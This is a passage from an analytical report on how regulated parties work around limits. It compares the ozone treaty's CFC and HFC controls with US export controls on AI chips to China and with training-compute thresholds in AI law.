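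The rule also gave countries a reason to join. A country that stayed outside could sell CFCs only at home or to other outsiders, a market that shrank as more countries joined, and one that had no factory of its own risked losing its supply. The effect of this threat is hard to separate from that of the fund, because both were in place by the early 1990s. Today all 198 possible parties belong to the Protocol. The parties can repeat the method for each new chemical, as they did in 1997 when they banned trade in the pesticide methyl bromide with countries that had not ratified the amendment covering it.

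Trade among members was harder to control. During the grace period, factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs that factories elsewhere could not, and in the 1990s smugglers brought some of these CFCs into the United States and Europe. Old equipment is also traded. KBC mentions a 2020 study that found widespread dumping of inefficient air conditioners with obsolete refrigerants in ten African countries. The machines are cheap to buy, but they use a lot of electricity and keep up demand for the old gases for years.

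### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

By 2010 the treaty had banned almost all production of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the gas had risen.

They worked this out from the amount in the air. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 at a slow, known rate, so scientists can calculate how fast the total should fall if none were added. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5,000 kilotonnes and loses 2 percent, or 100 kilotonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 50 kilotonnes, another 50 must have entered the air. Old foams and refrigerators leak some CFC-11 every year, but that leakage should decline as less remains in them.

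Montzka and colleagues found that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. This implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, and old equipment could not plausibly explain the increase. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, so the source was in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose together with other pollutants from eastern Asia.

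In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the location. They used frequent measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese one, and ran weather models backwards to trace where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was roughly half of the global increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other regions without a station close enough to detect it.

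EIA investigators had meanwhile visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom admitted to using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, which was becoming scarce as the HCFC limits tightened. The treaty banned CFC-11 production outright, so producers had to hide it, but the limits on the substitute had helped to make CFC-11 profitable again.

China stepped up inspections, and global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around their level before 2012. So the violation lasted about six years, and most of the drop in emissions came within about a year of the first paper. Foam made with the illegal gas will go on leaking for decades, and nobody knows exactly how much there is.

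### Feedstocks and HFC-23

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as *feedstock*, meaning that factories turn them into something else. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption assumed only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and production would decline. Both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use rose 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent of the chemicals escape, according to the study's figures as reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times what they would be at the 2000 level of use and the assumed 0.5 percent escape rate.

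Part of this growth is displacement, because factories use some of these feedstocks to make HFCs and newer refrigerants. They use much of the rest to make plastics such as Teflon, for which demand would have grown anyway. Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, feedstock emissions will delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree and postponed the decision.

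HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22 and, tonne for tonne, warms the planet more than 14,000 times as much as carbon dioxide. From the mid-2000s the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones, gave factories carbon credits for burning it. Michael Wara, a Stanford researcher, calculated in 2007 that destroying the gas would cost about €100 million while the credits would bring in €4.7 billion. Some factories could earn more from destroying HFC-23 than from selling HCFC-22, which encouraged them to make more HCFC-22, itself an ozone-depleting chemical.

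The market for these credits ended in 2015. The Kigali Amendment now requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Multilateral Fund pays for some of the work, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. Because the fund covers only the extra cost, a factory has no reason to produce more of the gas.

But the air still contains far more new HFC-23 than governments report. The treaty's expert panels put the gap at 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes a year, equivalent to about 130 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gap has been wide since 2015. The technology panel noted that this coincided with the end of the credits but called any link speculative. Factories may be concealing emissions by venting gas they claim to burn, or the methods for estimating emissions may be poor. EIA acknowledges that emissions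 have fallen recently, though they remain well above the reported amounts. At the 2025 meeting, some delegates questioned the point of requesting yet another report.

### The ozone layer today

Countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. The last full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Reimann and colleagues give a much later date for recovery outside the polar regions, about 2073, probably because they track the chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere rather than the thickness of the ozone layer. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*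 (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole measured 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

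### Why displacement was easier to follow here

Negotiators and regulators had only a few CFC producers to deal with. One of them, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply in the 1980s. These companies were also well placed to sell the substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs, which were newer and more expensive. They could therefore profit when limits made CFCs scarce and customers needed replacements, and DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Later restrictions on HCFCs and HFCs created a market for their replacements too.

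Long-lived gases also mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can check the world total without entering a factory or trusting a government's figures. Finding the source is harder because it requires a monitoring station downwind, and large parts of the world still have no stations. The parties have been discussing sites for new ones since 2024.

Measurement alone would not have closed the gap. The United States and the Soviet Union could also detect most of each other's underground nuclear tests, but they kept testing for decades because both wanted to. Almost every government valued CFCs only for their use in products such as refrigerators and foam, so once another chemical could do the same job at a tolerable price, they had little reason to oppose closing the gap.

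## Controls on AI chips for China since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run large AI models. It imposed these export controls on its own, not through an agreement made after a crisis, but they are worth comparing with the treaties because companies have had longer to find ways around them than around any other limit on AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules to stop China from using American technology to develop weapons, spy and mount cyberattacks. The same chips can be used for a video app or in a military laboratory, so the controls restrict Chinese companies' computing power in general. They should be judged by their effect on that computing power.

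### Chips built to fall under the limits

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a *processing performance* of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links leave chips waiting for data. Requiring both limits also exempted gaming cards, which calculate fast but lack such fast links.

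Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, was then selling the A100, which does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 624 by 8 bits gives 4,992, just over the performance limit, and the chip's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of its next chip, the H100, with slower links.

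| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | no licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | no licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | no licence needed until April 2025 |
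| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H800's performance was more than three times the limit, but the chip was still legal because the rule applied only to chips that reached both the performance limit and the link-speed limit. Officials had set the link-speed limit at the A100's speed, so they must have known that a slower version would fall below it. It's less clear whether they expected Nvidia to make one within weeks.

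The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. It replaced link speed with *performance density*, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each under the performance limit, for the buyer to recombine. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law firm's analysis, exporters also had to notify the government about "gray zone" chips that stayed under the main limits but defeated the purpose of the rule, and licensing spread to 43 countries through which chips might reach China.

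Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, which fell below the new limits. The lowest of these covered nearly all modern data-centre chips with a performance of 2,400 or more, and those above 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. The H20 had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has faster memory than the H100, so it is poor for training and good for *inference*, which means running a trained model. Producing each word requires reading a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If a Chinese company bought one H20 for every H100 it could no longer get, the displacement rate, L, would be 1. For training, r is 2,368 divided by 15,832, or about 0.15, so the rule would have removed 85 percent of the computing power. For inference, r is close to 1, so the rule would have removed almost nothing.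 The 2022 version achieved little by the same calculation, since the H800 could do all the arithmetic of an H100 and was slower only at communicating with other chips.

### What DeepSeek trained on H800s

The best-known product of these chips is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the model's technical report, the company trained it on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as leading American models of the time. After DeepSeek followed it with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

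DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links. The model consists of many specialised parts spread across machines, and they limited how many machines each piece of text could be sent to. They also reserved some of each chip's processing units for moving data, and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit. The 2022 limit on link speed hindered DeepSeek, but a skilled team could make up for much of it in software.

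DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until October 2023, so its success is evidence against the 2022 thresholds rather than against restricting chips, although many people concluded that the controls had failed. The $5.6 million is the cost of only the final training run. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, which need far more chips than one successful run, and a company with ten times as many chips can try ten times as many ideas.

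Outsiders can't fully check DeepSeek's claims about its hardware. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that the company had obtained large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

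### Licences in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China too, this time because of the chip's memory and link speeds. Three months later the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly to help Chinese chipmakers, so some of the fall in American chip sales to China since then is due to Beijing.

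President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into a rule in January. The bureau had presumed it would refuse applications to sell chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. One of them is that the exporter may send China no more than half the volume of that product that it sells in the United States. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance that triggered the 2022 controls.

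The ozone treaty's members mostly tightened their limits over time. With the chip controls, a single government could tighten or loosen the limits quickly without anyone else's agreement.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on a data centre in another country and sending its data over the internet. The controls applied to shipping chips, and BIS had long advised that providing computing power alone was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the latest rule as a reversal of this official position.

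Chinese companies used the gap. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These are one analyst's claims, but trade patterns are consistent with them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers as demand for the chips collapsed in China.

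Part of that growth has other causes. Singapore stopped approving most new data centres between 2019 and 2022, which sent builders across the border into Malaysia before the chip controls existed. ByteDance also has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would have wanted computers near them. But these reasons don't explain why Chinese companies would train their models abroad, which requires moving huge datasets across borders, rather than at home. The controls are the most likely reason for that.

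For commercial AI, r is close to 1 because chips rented abroad can do the same computations as chips in China. For military work it is probably lower, because an army would be reluctant to send secret data to a foreign provider. The provider can also cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall a chip that China already has.

American officials knew about this gap well before they closed it. In October 2023 they banned exports of the chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips went, but did not say whether the ban covered renting. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of chips that most countries could import, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left a warning, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, that supplying data centres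 that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that since November 2023 they had needed a licence to sell the chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could apparently rent them from another company there.

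### Smuggling and the Megaspeed allegations

Smuggling counts as concealment because it breaks the rule instead of using a gap in it. Traders typically buy servers through a company in a third country, name a false end user and ship the servers on to China.

There is no reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they would have about as much computing power as 940,000 H20s, which is close to the one million or so H20s that analysts estimate Nvidia sold legally that year. At the low end of the range, smuggling would have been a minor problem. Prosecutors have proved much smaller amounts in court. In December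 2025, on the day that Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The largest current dispute concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The National Law Review (2026) mentions allegations that it diverted chips to China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, says the US government has reportedly wanted to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names companies that need special permission to receive American goods. The allegations are unproven. Megaspeed has said it follows American export law, and Nvidia has said its own checks found no diversion. If the chips are still in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers merely rent them, the case concerns the gap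 in the rules rather than smuggling.

Smuggling chips and renting their computing power are partly substitutes. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* asks why anyone would divert chips when renting out their computing power seemed to be legal. So a rule that closes the rental market may push some customers towards smugglers.

### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that the data centre will give Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other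 countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran, the same way.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, summed across all the chips these customers can access. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 scores 36,000, so it takes 334. This is why some news reports put the limit at about 750 chips and others at about 330. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send more than twice as much without a licence.

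DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s total 32 million units, almost three times the limit. But DeepSeek could have done the same 2.788 million chip-hours of work on 757 H100s in about five months instead of two. Under the rule, Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for a training run on the scale of late 2024. The rule mainly limits the much larger runs that leading developers have done since, and the many experiments behind them.

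The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing its chips among them. An operator offering Chinese customers 2,000 H100s would provide nearly 32 million units in total, even if it put 500 chips in each of four buildings so that no site exceeded 8 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites count as linked when their operators network them to share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are connected only digitally. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the rule can therefore still cover a cloud spread over many places.

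The drafters tried to anticipate other ways around it:

- If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has received the chips, the owner or operator needs a licence then. BIS treats the new use as a "transfer" of the chip, because its powers are over goods.
- An intermediary doesn't help. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies.
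- Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are, and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use.

Exporters also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. An American company can therefore receive chips for a Malaysian data centre without this licence, but it still can't rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

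### What the new rule leaves open

The largest gap is inside the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents it. Such a company would at least be easy for American authorities to see. But if the aim is to limit Chinese developers' computing power, the chips' location makes little difference to what they can train.

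Small purchases also remain legal. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several operators with unrelated data centres. This would help little in training one large model, because the sites would have to share results constantly and would then probably count as linked. It could work well for inference, where each site can answer its own users' questions, so inference is harder to restrict than training, as with the H20.

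The third gap is deliberate. Data centres that Chinese companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or suggests products, need no licence if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. WilmerHale quotes a strict definition that requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommending and excludes anything that generates new content. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so someone would have to check what software is running on them.

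It is also uncertain whether BIS has the authority to do all this. It had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. BIS now calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and maintains that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of the centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers such statements about past deals contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks them. If BIS is right, some of the renting that looked like legal displacement was a violation, though companies could hardly have known this from the agency's own advice.

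### Reactions since November

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the end of loopholes that he said China had exploited "for years". China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Vanguard USA reports that, shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

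Some critics think politics decided the timing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned (he has since been reinstated) and amid the reports about Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the controversy over Huang had driven the rule. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, called it "rather hasty" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* and attributed it to domestic pressure and rivalry between departments.

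The scandal may have prompted the rule, but the gap had been public knowledge for almost two years. Haste is more evident in what the rule leaves unclear. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

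### Whether the controls have worked

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become secretive. It also classified machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rents did not count as Chinese. The gap between developers is therefore probably narrower than the gap between countries.

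Nvidia's accounts are better evidence of the controls' effect than the gap itself, which could also come from American companies spending far more. Before the 2023 revision, China and the other restricted countries regularly made up 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Within a few months, that share had fallen to around 5 percent. Chinese companies had the money and wanted the chips, so without the controls they would presumably have bought several times as many. Rented and smuggled chips replaced some of the lost sales, but they would have to replace nearly all of them for L to approach 1, and even the higher smuggling estimates don't suggest that.

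Huang, the most prominent critic of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 because Nvidia had lost half of its share of the Chinese market, while Chinese rivals such as Huawei had gained customers and a reason to improve. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but his argument deserves an answer. American licensing doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, and every Chinese company that learns to use them will be harder to influence later. For now, limited supply holds back their use. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was shipping millions. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal long before 2022, so part of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway.

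Dario Amodei defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, so he is not neutral. He argued that Washington had not yet banned most of DeepSeek's chips when they were shipped, and that a few tens of thousands of chips were far fewer than the millions that future systems would need. On this view, the controls should be judged by how many chips China lacks, and one good Chinese model is little evidence of that.

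The effect on models looks smaller than the effect on chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is a short delay for a fivefold difference in computing power. Researchers publish methods that others can copy, and engineers short of chips have more reason to use them efficiently, as DeepSeek's engineers did. But the average covers years in which Chinese companies could buy H800s or H20s or rent H100s abroad, so it doesn't measure what a tighter rule would have done.

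The controls have probably cut Chinese computing power substantially, more for training than for inference, and delayed Chinese models by months rather than years. They would have cut more if Washington had closed known gaps sooner. Washington took one year to restrict the A800 and H800, about 18 months to restrict the H20, and more than three years to replace the 2023 revision's vague wording on renting with a clear rule. Companies can order chips or sign rental contracts much faster, and the chips they bought in the meantime are still running.

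## AI limits set by training compute

The chip controls limit who can get hardware. Other laws and proposals set thresholds for *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and these apply no matter who owns the chips. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the thresholds are powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

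The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for a language model's training compute, which is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model trained on H800 chips, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

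### Two legal duties and a proposed ban

| Limit | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | notification, safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | in force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | published safety information, incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| MIRI proposal: monitoring | 10^22 | declaration, approval and oversight | proposal |
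| MIRI proposal: post-training | 10^23 | ban | proposal |
| MIRI proposal: training | 10^24 | ban | proposal |

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument.

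The ban is a proposal from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) summarises the ban's thresholds. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about three times MIRI's.

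No binding international limit on training compute appears to exist as of December 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

A developer above the EU's or California's threshold can continue if it does the required work, which costs little compared with the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. A company that wants the $70 million model is unlikely to build the $7 million one just to avoid tests and reports, many of which it would produce anyway. Under a ban, the company couldn't continue by doing extra work, so every other route to the same capability would become more valuable. Goodhart made the same point about stricter bank rules.

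There is no public evidence that any developer has changed a training run to stay under a threshold. This is only weak evidence that none has, because outsiders rarely see the plans for a run, but it is consistent with the fact that developers would gain little by doing so.

Training compute can also drift downward for reasons unrelated to the limits. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. The likely reason was commercial, because further training of a smaller model was improving results faster than another huge initial run would have. Neither American threshold of 10^26 was in force when OpenAI released the two models, because President Trump had revoked President Biden's reporting order in January 2025 and California had not yet passed its law. Both models were very probably above the EU's threshold.

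### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators want to know which models might be dangerous before those models exist. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available. Developers plan it in advance because it costs so much. More compute predictably lowers a model's error rate, which tends to make the model more capable. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

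Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a worse model.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. It correlates imperfectly with error rates, error rates with capability, and capability with risk. They would therefore use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and base most decisions about safeguards on that examination.

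The measurement of training compute is also not very reliable. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. The Commission accepts an estimate with an error of up to 30 percent. An error of that size matters little when models differ by factors of ten, but a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that slightly exceeded 10^25.

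The argument that compute limits are hard to circumvent depends on developers keeping the same methods. They could run a smaller model for longer, train it on a stronger model's answers, start from a model someone else trained, or find a more efficient algorithm.

### Running a smaller model for longer

None of the threshold regimes that Ansari surveys in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty based on inference. The EU's gap is partly due to timing. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model, that September. Such models tend to do better when they write out more of their working. A few researchers had already estimated how inference could replace training, but the Act's drafters had not seen a leading company build a product on that idea.

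The philosopher Toby Ord set out the danger to thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute, the exponent of its equivalent training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8. The model would therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would still be within MIRI's limit, even though it would match models trained with well over California's limit.

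Ord recognised that many methods stop improving long before they can use so much inference. But he thought this limit was rising quickly, since OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. He expected the problem to appear first where someone spends heavily on a few important tasks.

In August 2026, during a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposal depends partly on the answer, Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument against public data. The analysis matched released models' scores on four tests with their estimated training compute and the number of tokens they generated, then averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use.

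In every half-year of releases, scores rose as models used more tokens and then flattened. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Some of that lead may come from better methods, because the models with the most compute tend to be recent, but the results suggest that inference can replace training only up to a point.

Up to the plateau, a fairly modest increase in inference compute can make up for less training compute. Ruiloba Portilla says that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). The token counts behind this claim give a lower figure of 14 times, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Both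 figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

Even 14 may be too high as a multiple of computing, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller and needs fewer operations for each token. If it were a third of the size, 14 times the tokens would take only about five times the computing.

Using more tokens to make up for less training compute seems to work worst on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On an easier test of handling customer requests, the smaller model gained more. If this holds generally, extra tokens alone won't enable a small model to do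 the tasks that worry governments most. But the comparison covers only one pair of models at two settings each. The wider dataset is sparse and leans towards science and mathematics. It also leaves out the method of generating many answers and keeping the best, which may improve a small model's results further.

### A one-off cost becomes a cost per use

A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Suppose a task costs 1 cent on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 14 cents on one trained with 10^25. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the smaller model saves $63 million in training. The extra 13 cents per task uses up that saving after about 485 million tasks, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can reach within days. For someone with 10,000 difficult tasks that each cost $10 on the larger model and $140 on the smaller one, the smaller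 model adds only $1.3 million.

A training threshold therefore burdens mass use much more than occasional, high-value use. A company that offers free answers can't afford a fourteenfold rise in cost, but an intelligence agency that wants one working cyberattack probably can.

How much harm the rule removes depends on which uses do the harm. Suppose one use in ten is worth the higher price and moves to the smaller model, so the displacement rate, L, is 0.1. If every use does the same harm, r is 1 and the rule removes 1 − L × r, or 90 percent, of the harm. If the uses that move did all the harm, each does ten times the average, so r is 10, L × r is 1, and the rule removes none of the harm.

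The need for more computing power per use still has some benefits. Ord notes that with a fixed number of chips, scaling inference up by a factor of 100 means that only a hundredth as many copies of a model can run at once. This would slow any danger that depends on running many copies, such as thousands of them doing AI research. Needing more hardware also makes heavy use easier to detect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of hardware, they may be feasible only in large data centres that inspectors would already have to monitor under a ban on training.

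Falling prices could erode this protection. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimate varies greatly with the method. At that rate, a fourteenfold penalty would disappear in seven or eight months. But much of the fall came from newly trained models, so a ban on large training runs would slow it.

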